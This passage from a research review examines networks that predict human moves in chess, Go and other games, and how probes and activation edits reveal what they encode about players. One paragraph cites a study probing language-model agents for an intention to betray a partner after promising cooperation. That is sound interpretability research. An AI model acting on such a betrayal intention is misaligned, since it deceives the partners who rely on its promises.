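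The problem is Otter's board-only baseline, which scores 5.64 points lower than Maia-2 despite receiving the same information. Some of that gap comes from differences in the test positions. Maia-2's figure comes from Tang and colleagues' own test, while Otter's test includes openings, which are harder to predict. But even in the middlegame, the board-only version reached only 49.3% accuracy. The gain in the early moves is also suspicious. Over the first ten half-moves, history and the clock together raised accuracy from 39.5% to 52.1%, although so few pieces have moved by then that the board already shows most of what has happened. Much of Otter's apparent gain from history would probably disappear with a better board-only network.

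Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested more carefully whether clock information improves prediction. They trained two networks with Maia-3's design on the same data for the same number of steps. One received both players' remaining time, the time control and the time spent on each of the last eight half-moves, while the other received zeros in their place. On about 1.5 million positions, the network with clock information matched 56.19% of human moves and the other matched 55.46%. The difference of 0.73 percentage points grew to 2.45 when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. Three pairs of shorter training runs showed the same pattern.

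The clock affects the quality of the predicted moves more than these figures suggest. Dziwniel and Lu drew moves at random from each network's probabilities and assessed them with Stockfish. In positions where people had almost no time left, the people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the boards the same but gave the network with the clock time inputs from a player with plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

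This intervention on the inputs shows that the network uses them. It does not show that the network represents a hurried state of mind, because the time left is a public fact about the game, like the position of the king. The record of recent thinking times is more promising, since a quick reply is one sign that a player has missed a threat. A network with this input could in principle estimate blind spots better than Maia-2 can, but Dziwniel and Lu did not look for such an estimate.

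Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter, a network that predicts human moves, underpredicts blunders. The problem lies largely in counting only the most likely move. If 30% of players leave a queen attacked, a well-trained network will give those moves a combined probability of 30%, yet its top choice may save the queen every time. Drawing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities brings the blunders back. Tarun Kumar S instead attributes the problem to how little weight such rare events receive in training, but the training loss is lowest when a network matches the frequency of every move, including rare ones.

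| Network | Inputs besides the current board and ratings | Accuracy | Test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 12 half-moves in the original design | 51.6% | Blitz, 2022 |
| Maia-2 | None | 52.0% | Blitz, 2022 |
| Allie, without search | All earlier moves, time control | 55.7% | Blitz, 2022 |
| Maia-3 | Seven earlier positions | 57.1% | Blitz, 2022 |
| Otter | Last 20 moves, clock | 55.2% | Rapid, 2025 |
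| Maia-3 design with clock (23 million weights) | Seven earlier positions, clock, recent thinking times | 56.2% | Bullet, blitz and rapid, 2026 |

The last two rows are not comparable with the others or with each other. For example, the 2022 test set leaves out moves made in time trouble, while the 2026 set includes them.

### Calculation and personal style

Search made Maia's predictions worse, but it has since helped predict the moves of the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish score each one by searching ahead, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the scores. For blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. In a smaller experiment, Carlson trained two versions that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's scores. The version without them barely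 improved on Maia-3, so the benefit came from the search.

Below 2800, Matilda reduced Maia-3's loss by less than 1%. This is little evidence that weaker players calculate less, because Carlson supplied engine scores for blitz games only above 2800. An experiment on Go is more informative because it compares versions with and without search for both amateurs and professionals. Search made almost no difference to the predictions for amateurs and reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals. The reduction for professionals held even in games from 2014–15, a period mostly before players could study with superhuman engines.

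The engine's scores describe the board, not the player. They help predict moves because elite players usually see why a tempting move fails, so their beliefs about it tend to be true. Dennett, Bennett and Harman identified this shortcut of predicting from one's own knowledge in 1978, and it works best for the players who overlook the least.

Other networks adapt to individual players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduces Maia4All, which replaces the list of numbers for each rating band with one for each player. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), training starts with a pool of prototype players who have about 2,500 games each. A second network then matches a new player to these prototypes to find starting values for that player's list. According to Carlson, Maia4All needs only about 20 games from the new player.

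Matilda has a similar list of 32 numbers per player, which begins to improve predictions after about 60 of the player's moves. The list reduces the loss by 1.39% for players rated 1000–1250 but by 0.28% for those rated 2250–2500. These lists are trait variables, which stay the same from move to move, so they could record that a player tends to overlook long diagonals but not that the player has overlooked one in the current position.

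### Explicit strategies and oversights

None of these networks contains a variable that its designers intended as a belief, a plan or an oversight. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* describes a system that comes closer, and claims a 25% improvement over Maia. Its designers turned advice from chess textbooks into short programs that track, for example, whether a player is controlling the centre, developing pieces quickly or pinning an enemy piece. A simple classifier takes the state of these programs before and after a candidate move and predicts whether a person played it. The classifier was trained on the openings of only 5,000 games and was right more than 80% of the time. The designers also retrained Maia on openings, and it scored between 47% and 53%.

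These percentages measure different things. Maia has to pick one move from all the legal ones, while the classifier judges one move at a time on data with equal numbers of played and unplayed moves, where guessing gives 50%. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and the classifier correctly classifies 82% of them, whether played or not. It would usually accept the move the person played, but it would also accept about 0.18 × 29 ≈ 5 moves the person did not play. It would still have to choose among these moves, which is the hard part of Maia's task. When the designers switched to predicting how likely each move was, which is closer to what Maia does, they could not match Maia's performance.

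Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, report an even larger improvement of up to 39.1%, but against a benchmark of their own. They trained seven simple language models, one for each skill level, which predict a move from the previous four as if the moves were words. Their system estimates the players' level from the game so far and uses the corresponding model, while the benchmark uses whichever of the seven makes the most confident prediction. The improvement therefore shows that choosing a model by skill works better than choosing by confidence. They did not compare the system with Maia. The 39.1% figure counts a prediction as correct if any of the top three moves matches the one played. For the top prediction alone, the improvement was at most 6.6%, and it almost vanished by the 50th half-move. The models do not represent the board and can propose illegal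 moves.

The best example of a predictor with an explicit variable for oversights comes from a simpler game, a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The model in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) evaluates a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the most promising line of play and discarding moves that look much worse than the best one. Before each move, it also drops some features at random for the whole search, so a simulated player missing the feature for the opponent's three-in-a-row will fail to block it.

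Van Opheusden and colleagues tested the model against people's moves, thinking times and eye movements, and found that stronger players search deeper. The model's oversights are weaker than the blind spot in the queen position because it randomly chooses which features to drop again for each move. A simulated player who has just missed a threat is therefore no more likely than before to miss it again. In this respect the model resembles model A, whose lapses are independent, rather than model B.

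In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained networks on 10,874,547 games of four-in-a-row and compared them with this model. The best network predicted moves more accurately than the model, and they used it to identify what the model was missing. When a model predicts a move badly, it may lack something, or people may simply be inconsistent in that position. If a network predicts well where the model fails, there must be a pattern in people's moves that the model misses. The comparison led them to add three mechanisms to the model, ranging from a simple preference among opening moves to changes in how it plans near the end of the game.

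### Learning from choices without a theory

Explicit variables can also make predictions worse if they embody the wrong theory. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had 101 people, two thirds of them with depression or bipolar disorder, choose repeatedly between two buttons, one of which was more likely to deliver a snack. A standard model of such choices, Q-learning, assumes that people keep an estimate Q of each button's value and update it after pressing the button:

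Q ← Q + α(*r* − Q)

Here *r* is the reward and α is the speed of learning. The higher a button's Q, the more likely the person is to press it. Q is a player-state variable because it represents what the person currently believes the button is worth.

Under this rule a reward always makes a person more likely to press the same button again. But healthy participants and those with depression were more likely to switch immediately after a reward, which no setting of α can reproduce. Dezfouli and colleagues compared Q-learning with a learner model, a recurrent network that carries some of its activations forward from each step to the next. They fitted it to people's past choices to predict their next one. It received only the previous press and its outcome, yet it learned the tendency to switch. It also learned that participants with bipolar disorder, and to some extent those with depression,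 tended to alternate between the buttons in runs of equal length.

The comparison was reasonably fair. After standard Q-learning failed, Dezfouli and colleagues built a more flexible version that could also learn to switch after rewards, and added a logistic regression that used up to 18 previous trials. They tested every model on people whose choices it had not been trained on, so memorising the training data could not improve a network's score. The learner model still had the lowest loss in all three groups. As a recurrent network, it had the advantage of being able to adjust to each person as their choices came in, while the other models used the same settings for an entire group. Its better predictions did little to improve diagnosis, since it assigned 52% of participants to the correct group, against 50% for the flexible version of Q-learning.

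Binz and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach on a far larger scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment. As in the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, the specialised models used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each participant's earlier choices.

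Critics have mostly disputed what these predictions mean. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, point out that Centaur can recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions in some transcripts with misleading ones that should have changed people's choices completely. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the cognitive models did. Model C fails in the same way when someone warns White about the bishop, continuing an established pattern after the reason for it has gone.

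### How much is left to explain

A network's loss limits how much better any predictor could do, including one with perfect knowledge of the player's mind. Let *m* be some fact about the player's mental state. The most that knowing *m* can reduce an ideal predictor's average loss is

H(move | inputs) − H(move | inputs, *m*),

where H is the average loss of an ideal predictor with the information listed after the bar. Neither term can be negative, and no real network can have an average loss below the first. The gain from *m* therefore cannot exceed the loss of a network that already exists. The smallest version of Maia-3 has an average loss of 1.387, which is the loss from a choice between four equally likely moves. Everything that players believe, plan and overlook has to fit within that amount, along with whatever is truly random.

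How much of this a mental variable could recover depends on where its value comes from. If a program infers *m* from the same inputs that the network receives, an ideal predictor gains nothing, because it already has those inputs. The variable might still help a real network learn from less data. A measurement from outside the game could help any predictor. If an eye-tracker showed whether White had noticed the bishop, the average loss in predicting whether White pushes the pawn would fall from 0.64 to 0.45, based on the earlier figures for the queen position, which no amount of training on boards and ratings could achieve.

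Monroe and colleagues suspect that predictions of weaker players' moves can't improve much. They distinguish error that a better model could remove from randomness inherent in the task, and suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but so inconsistent that accuracy levels off at around 50%. However, what counts as random depends on the model's inputs. The board alone doesn't show whether a player rated 1100 has noticed the bishop, but someone watching the player's eyes could tell. Monroe and colleagues think that history helps by reducing this apparent randomness, especially for weak players. Information about blind spots may therefore improve predictions most for the players who look most random.

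The score also does not show how a network arrives at its predictions, which is why Jiao and colleagues examined Maia-2's activations. Models B and C would earn identical scores on every recorded game, although only B has a variable for what White has seen. A higher score does not make such a variable more likely, either. In four-in-a-row, van Opheusden and colleagues built a representation of oversights into the planning model, but it predicts people's moves less accurately than a network in which nobody has identified such a variable.

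## Probing and editing what networks encode about other players

Networks with different internal variables can predict moves equally well, so researchers who want to know what a network represents about a player have to examine its activations. Their usual method comes from work on Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on move lists from 16 million randomly generated Othello games, without giving it the board or the rules. The network learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and probes could read the contents of the squares from its activations. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probes read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, although its input had not changed.

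Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes, which can do some computation of their own. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe is enough if it distinguishes the mover's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights also give researchers a simple way to edit the network:

x′ = x + α*d*

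Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer (one of the network's successive stages of computation), *d* is the probe's list of weights for some feature, and *α* sets the size of the change. A positive *α* raises the probe's output for that feature, and a negative *α* lowers it.

The effect of an edit depends on the layer where it is made. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks that have learned more than one version of Othello, and converts their activations from one version to another. Converting them in any of the first seven layers redirected the network's predictions throughout the game. In the eighth and last layer, the conversion worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on, because no later layers remained to process the edited activations. An edit just before the output can therefore change a prediction without changing the variable that earlier layers used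 to produce it.

### What a probe has to beat

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the method to chess. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares from the activations of a trained network, and 74.7% from those of an untrained network of the same design with random weights. Many squares are empty in most positions, so a probe can do fairly well by guessing. Random weights also scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still recover some of it. The evidence for an internal board is therefore the gap between the two figures.

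Some researchers also train a probe on random numbers in place of the network's activations. Random numbers contain no information about the game, so outperforming this control shows only that the activations carry some relevant information. A probe trained on the network's raw inputs is a stricter control. If it does as well as the probe trained on activations, the network may simply have passed on what it received. For instance, a probe for White's remaining time would succeed on almost any network that receives the clock as input.

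*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a similar control for language models that can promise to cooperate and then betray their partner. It compares a probe for the intention to betray with a classifier that receives only facts stated in the prompt, such as the agent's assigned persona and how often each player has defected. (The intention is the agent's own, so this probe does not test what the agent represents about its partner.)

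A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. Suppose a network's activations only list the cards in a poker hand. A nonlinear probe could learn that two kings make a pair, and its success would suggest that the network represents pairs even though only the probe does.

### Rating in a chess language model

Karvonen trained networks on 16 million games between people on Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. The larger network has 16 layers and 50 million weights, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. The strings did not include the players' ratings, so the network could estimate a rating only from the moves. Finding a rating inside this network is therefore more informative than finding one inside Maia-2, which receives ratings as input.

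The first rating probe estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 with an average error of 150 points on the trained network and 215 points on a randomised one. The error on the randomised network was this low because most ratings in the data lie between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is usually close. Karvonen therefore trained another probe to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the randomised one.

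Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength, so the probe might be detecting the overall level of play rather than one player's strength. Testing it on games between mismatched opponents could show which.

To test whether the network uses its estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 high-rated games and over 2,000 low-rated games, then subtracted the low-rated average from the high-rated one. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the network's activations should make it play like a stronger player, and subtracting the vector should make it play like a weaker one. The network then played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish in each condition, with a draw counting as half a win.

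| Starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The large improvement after random moves makes sense for a network trained to continue game records rather than to win. Twenty random moves look like the play of very weak players, and the rating probe put 99.4% of such games in the lower group. If the network also encodes the players as weak, it will predict more weak moves. The skill vector counteracts that encoding and recovers much of the lost strength.

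Subtracting a vector could also weaken a network's play by damaging it. Karvonen kept the share of legal moves above 98%, which rules out severe damage, but did not compare the skill vector with a random vector of the same size. Damage is unlikely to explain the improvement from 16.7% to 43.2%, however. More seriously, the experiment measured how well the edited network plays, not how well it predicts stronger people. The win rate would rise whether the vector meant "good move" or "strong player". Comparing the edited network's probabilities with the moves of players rated above 2050, including their typical mistakes, would help distinguish the two.

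Even so, this is good evidence for a trait variable, the second grade of player model, because the skill vector affects play throughout the game.

Karvonen also repeated the Othello edits by deleting a piece from the network's internal board just as the network was about to move it. On the board without that piece, 92% of the edited network's moves were legal, compared with about 41% for the unedited network, which often moved the missing piece. But deleting one pawn also made the neighbouring pawns harder to read from the activations. Such side effects would be a particular problem for anyone trying to edit the network's representation of what a player has noticed without changing its representation of the position.

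### A partner's speed, and the power to direct the partner

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. Mon-Williams and colleagues divided the work into preparing ingredients and serving soup, and varied how long one cook, the partner, had to wait between actions on each task. Some partners, for example, acted often when preparing ingredients but only every nine steps when serving. A recurrent network controlled the other cook and could also choose, at each step, which task the partner worked on. The network was rewarded for soup deliveries and, early in training, for useful steps towards them, but not for estimating the partner's speed.

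Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed on each task from the network's activations. At the start of an episode, before the network had seen the partner do anything, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the episode went on.

Two other networks of the same design served as controls. One trained with a single partner. The other, the non-influential control, trained with the full range of partners but could not direct them. Its partners instead changed tasks halfway through, so that it could observe their speed at both. The probes were most accurate for the network that had trained with varied partners and could direct them, less accurate for the network that had trained with one partner, and least accurate for the non-influential network.

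Nothing in that network's training required it to learn how partners differ, but its activations still contained some information about their speeds. A fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen, and a recurrent network's memory retains traces of this. Probing an untrained network would have measured how much information such traces contain, which the random-number baseline could not do. The probes were also trained and tested on the same partners in different episodes, so their accuracy does not show that they would work for new partners.

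The influential network also acts on what it has learned, which makes probe results harder to interpret. If it assigns a partner who serves quickly to serving, its activations contain that decision, and a probe could predict the partner's speed from it. The network must have distinguished between partners to make good assignments, but the probe cannot show whether the network stores "fast at serving" or only "this partner should serve". Editing the activations might have separated these possibilities, but Mon-Williams and colleagues did not do so.

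Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving with one who had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the network reassigned the new partner to serving. The network's activations also shifted from a pattern typical of partners who are fast at preparing ingredients to one typical of partners who are fast at serving. The network therefore updates its representation when the partner changes, but it still represents a trait, the partner's speed at each task, rather than what the partner currently believes or has overlooked.

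The effect of influence over the partner suggests which kinds of training produce player models. Information about the partner's speed is of little use to a network that cannot assign the partner's tasks, and the probes recovered much less of it in that condition. Similarly, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the network's own cook faster, the network settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner.

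If this extends to people, a system rewarded for how people respond to it may learn to encode the features that determine their responses, even if nobody designed it to model them. Training a human-move predictor instead favors any feature that improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could use that feature to influence the player.

One cooking game with artificial partners is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Overcooked also cannot show whether influence leads to representations of beliefs, because the partners always work on the task that the network assigns, so the network never has to persuade a partner or correct a misunderstanding. Networks should face more pressure to represent beliefs in games where they influence other players by changing what those players believe, such as games that involve bluffing.

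Designers can also train a network to represent a partner's more temporary states. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns to output the probability that its partner currently has a particular intention, such as picking up an onion. The network learned this player-state variable from labelled intentions in its training data rather than developing it by itself.

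### Hidden cards and the network's own beliefs

A poker network has to make predictions without seeing every card, so beliefs about the game are more useful to it than to a chess network. Kamel and colleagues trained a language model with the GPT-2 design and 87 million weights on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. They then trained probes to read two quantities from its activations.

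The rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, follows directly from the cards. A nonlinear probe identified it about 98% of the time, and a linear probe about 80%. Kamel and colleagues also used simulation to estimate equity, the chance that a hand will win. With the other players' cards hidden from the network, a nonlinear probe's estimates correlated with the simulated equity at r = 0.59, so they accounted for about 35% of its variation (0.59²).

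The nonlinear probe may have worked out some of the hand ranks itself. Both quantities were easiest to read in the network's early layers, where activations tend to stay close to the input. Kamel and colleagues report no control probe on a randomised network, which would have helped show how much the trained network contributed. They also report no edits, so it is unclear whether the network's predictions depend on either quantity. The reliance on nonlinear probes is a further weakness, because their theoretical argument implies that a linear probe should be able to read predictions from a stored belief state.

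Even a perfect estimate of equity would be the network's own belief about the game, not a belief it ascribes to an opponent. The probes did not test for ascribed beliefs, and such beliefs would have been of little use to the network because the simulated players did not adapt to one another.

The simulated players' randomly assigned styles would have been a natural target for a trait probe, although each style lasted only one hand and so gave the network little evidence to learn from.

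In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) probed a network that plays Indian rummy for information about the cards in its opponent's hand. Players in this game arrange 13 cards into sets and sequences and can see which discards their opponent picks up. Mohan trained the network mainly by reinforcement learning against simple programs. Linear probes recovered information about the opponent's hidden hand from the network's activations.

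Some of this success requires no inference, because the network's input records which discards the opponent has picked up. Anything more that the network infers is about hidden cards, not about what the opponent thinks the network is holding.

### Opponents in matrix games, poker and The Chameleon

General-purpose language models have read a great deal about people's beliefs, so they might represent opponents in ways that a network trained only on game records does not. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined three of them, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, without giving them any extra training on games. The models received the rules and the history as text and played three games:

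- In a matrix game, two players simultaneously choose action A or action B, and a table shows what each of them earns. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model does not know.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, each of three players receives one card from a deck of 20. After up to three rounds of betting, the highest card among the remaining players wins.
- In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word. Everyone gives a one-word clue, and the players then vote on who the chameleon is, meaning the player who does not know the word.

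Sobotka and colleagues tried to read five hidden quantities from the model's activations just before it acted. In the matrix games, these were the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The others were an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. The researchers also asked the models about each quantity in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for every quantity except the secret word. For that quantity, the researchers compared the activations directly with the model's representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe.

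The comparison favours the probes because, in the matrix games, they were trained on about 2,600 labelled examples, while the models answered without any such training. The probes might therefore have learned to compute the answers themselves. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, such as the payoffs and previous actions, and compared it with the probe on Llama's activations.

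For the Nash equilibrium, the raw-information predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did well above chance. The same was true for identifying which of two types of opponent the model was facing. Llama had evidently performed some of the calculations needed for both. For the opponent's strategy, however, the predictor came close to matching the probe. That strategy can be estimated by counting, since an opponent who has chosen A in 14 out of 20 rounds probably chooses it about 70% of the time. The result for the opponent's type is therefore better evidence that the model represents a trait of the other player.

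Sobotka and colleagues also measured how much the activations would shorten a message listing the opponents' types. Activations from the early layers did not shorten it, but those from Llama's best layer shortened it by 46%. This counts against the idea that the probe computed the types itself instead of decoding them from the activations, because a probe that could do so should also have succeeded on the early layers.

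Models that represented an opponent's type more clearly did not always play better against it. In the simplest version, the prompt gave the probability with which each type chose A. In the hardest, it gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play. The opponent's type was hardest to read from Llama's activations in this last version, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the simplest one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past actions, without representing the opponent's type. If so, they resemble a chess network that correctly predicts a player's next move from a simple rule.

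A model of a player should also change by the right amount with new evidence. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A 63% of the time and the other 28%. By Bayes' rule, seeing the opponent choose A should raise the log-odds that the opponent is the first type by log(0.63/0.28) ≈ 0.81. In early rounds, the estimates read from Llama's activations changed by about the right amount. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the models' actual and ideal updates had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates had become too small.

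To test whether the models use these estimates, Sobotka and colleagues added the probes' weights to the activations, as in the chess and Othello experiments. They then compared the edited model's action probabilities with those the model produced when the targeted fact was true, for example when the opponent held a higher card and bet accordingly. In the matrix games, editing moved the probabilities in the right direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in Kuhn poker or for the secret word in The Chameleon.

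The estimates may have little influence on the models' actions, or the models may use a more complex representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues regard both as failures to use readily available information, but the difference matters for identifying a player model. In the second case, the probe would have found information about the opponent but not the variable the model actually uses.

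They also calculated that, in about 95% of matrix games, the models would have raised their expected payoff by choosing the best response to the opponent's strategy as estimated from their activations. Llama gained only 34.4% of the difference between random and optimal play.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a neglected opponent model than it appears. It counts any improvement, including the small gain from removing a slight chance of choosing the worse action. Sobotka and colleagues also drew the payoffs at random, so in half the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In one of their example prompts, choosing B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent chooses A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent chooses B, so a player can choose correctly without any belief about the opponent. Some of the losses came from simpler failures, such as Llama's strong preference for whichever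 action was called A.

Newer models mostly avoid this problem in the simplest games. OpenAI does not give researchers access to the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, so Sobotka and colleagues used the model's stated beliefs instead. Acting on those beliefs would have improved the model's payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

Sobotka and colleagues call all the estimates "internal beliefs", but they define these as estimates of true facts about the game and do not claim that they are beliefs in the psychological sense. The chameleon's identity comes closest to a mental state of another player, because the chameleon is the player who does not know the secret word. But the rules assign this ignorance at the start, and a model could represent it simply as a role. The word that the chameleon currently suspects would be a clearer example of a mental state.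 That belief can be false and can change after every clue, and the other players need to anticipate it to choose a safe clue.

### Representations of another player's beliefs

| Study | Quantity read from activations | What it describes | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | Rating | Trait | Changes playing strength |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Speed at each task | Trait | Not tested |
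| Kamel and colleagues | Hand rank and equity | The game | No results reported |
| Mohan | Opponent's cards | Hidden fact about the game | No results reported |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Opponent's strategy | Trait | Right direction about 70% of the time |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Opponent's card and secret word | Hidden facts about the game | At or near chance |

These studies provide evidence that networks encode trait variables and beliefs about the game, but little evidence that they encode player-state variables. This is partly because labels are scarce, since simulators and game databases seldom record what a player believed at a particular moment. The probes on Maia-2 also used questions about the board.

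*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) identifies a similar limitation in tests that ask language models about hidden information. In games such as Werewolf, Mafia and poker, the hidden fact is usually a role or card that a player receives at the start. The paper instead uses a game in which players secretly choose which of their pieces is royal and can change that choice during play. The hidden fact is closer to a changing mental state because it depends on the player's own decision, but it is still not a belief that could be false, such as White's belief that the queen is safe.

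Some recent systems represent another player's beliefs because their designers built or trained them to do so. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that calculates how an opponent's beliefs will change over several steps and uses the result to choose actions that influence those beliefs. The method belongs to the causal grade, but only because its designers supplied the rule by which beliefs change.

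*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language model to summarise its partner in special tokens. In the test, which is set in a kitchen, one player puts three ingredients in separate cupboards and leaves, and another player moves them. The model has to predict where the first player will look for them. ToM2Vec did better than the methods it was compared with, but a model could also answer correctly by applying the rule that people look where they last put things.

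A language model may also learn to separate other people's beliefs from its own information without being designed to. *Mechanist* (2026) reports components that emerge during ordinary pretraining and handle attributed beliefs separately from world knowledge, although it tested them on written questions and not on opponents in a game.

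## Maia-2: predicting a missed threat that the network has registered

When its rating input is set low, Maia-2 often predicts that a player will ignore a threat. If the input is raised and the board stays the same, it predicts that the player will deal with the threat. Jiao and colleagues investigated what changes inside the network between the two settings.

They compare two hypotheses. Under the first, skill-dependent knowledge encoding, a low skill setting leaves the network with less information about the board, so in the queen position its activations would no longer clearly show that the bishop attacks the queen. Under the second, skill-dependent knowledge externalization, the activations still contain this information, but it has less effect on the predicted move.

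If the first hypothesis were true, Maia-2 could not represent a weak player as overlooking a threat, because its activations would not encode the threat.

### Positions where the rating decides the move

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 at each of its 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, on positions from Lichess games. They always gave both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a worse move at low settings, switched to the engine's best move at some rating, and stayed with it at every higher setting. The study uses only the 1,147,280 of these, about half, in which the move predicted at the lowest setting was a blunder.

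This is a selected sample. Tang and colleagues found such switches in about 22% of their own test positions. In the rest, Maia-2 might predict the best move at every skill level, predict it at none, or go back and forth as skill increases.

The probes covered 172 yes-or-no questions about the board, which the researchers call concepts. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others concern forks, pins, open files, the safety of the king and queen, and similar features. In the queen position, the answer for b2 is yes because the white queen there has one attacker and no defender. The answer for g7 is no because the white queen attacks the bishop there, but the black king defends it. A short program can work out all the answers from the current position.

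These simple questions cover most of the difference between the blunders and the best moves. In 93.6% of the positions, the move predicted for a high rating addressed at least one concept that the move predicted for a low rating did not.

### The same board facts at every rating

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every question at every rating setting, after each of Maia-2's two attention blocks. For each question, the answer was yes in half the positions, so guessing would give 50%. The probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy on a given question varied little across the 11 settings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points.

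The probes could be equally accurate at every rating setting even if the network encoded the threat to the queen differently at 1100 and 2000. The researchers therefore tested each probe on activations from the settings it had not been trained on. Average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy was lowest, at about 93%, when probes trained at the highest setting were tested at the lowest. The rating changes the activations slightly, but the network encodes the board facts in nearly the same way across settings.

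These results count against the first hypothesis, but Maia-2's design already made that hypothesis unlikely. The early layers process the board without receiving the ratings, and each attention block adds to their output instead of replacing it. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to list the legal moves in every position, whatever the players' ratings, so the network has to keep basic facts about the board available even when it is predicting a beginner's move. The legal moves show what White can capture, but not directly what Black is threatening. Jiao and colleagues report no probes of an untrained network or of the raw board, so it is unclear how much of the 96% is due to processing that Maia-2 learned.

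Knowledge of more advanced concepts does seem to vary with the rating. In earlier probes of Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the activations at higher rating settings, but that whether a player had two bishops or could capture the enemy queen was equally easy to read at every setting. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also reports that many concepts become easier to read as the level of play a network emulates rises.

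The findings are compatible because Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out concepts that require looking ahead. They acknowledge that their concepts do not cover plans of several moves or long-term judgements. A low rating setting may well make Maia-2 worse at assessing who is winning, but the network still represents the bishop's attack on the queen.

### Recovering the best move

If the threat is still in the activations, it should be possible to make the network act on it. Jiao and colleagues first tried this by retraining Maia-2's output layer, which contains 8.2% of the network's weights and turns the final 1,024 activations into a score for every move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using the best move as the correct answer at every rating setting. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so the probe results stayed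 the same.

In a second experiment they changed the activations instead, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. For each concept they picked the features that best indicated its presence, multiplied them by factors of 2 to 20, and let Maia-2 finish its prediction. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

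| Change to Maia-2 | Best move predicted, ratings below 1200 | Concept ignored | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 93.7% | 52.5% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% | 83.8% | 47.3% |
| Features for the concept amplified | 42.7% | 48.6% | 32.1% |
| New output layer, trained at the highest rating only | 80.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| New output layer, trained at all ratings | 82.8% | 4.1% | 8.0% |

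The last two columns cover only the settings at which the unedited network had not yet switched to the best move. A move ignores a concept if it does nothing about it, for example by leaving an attacked piece in place without defending it.

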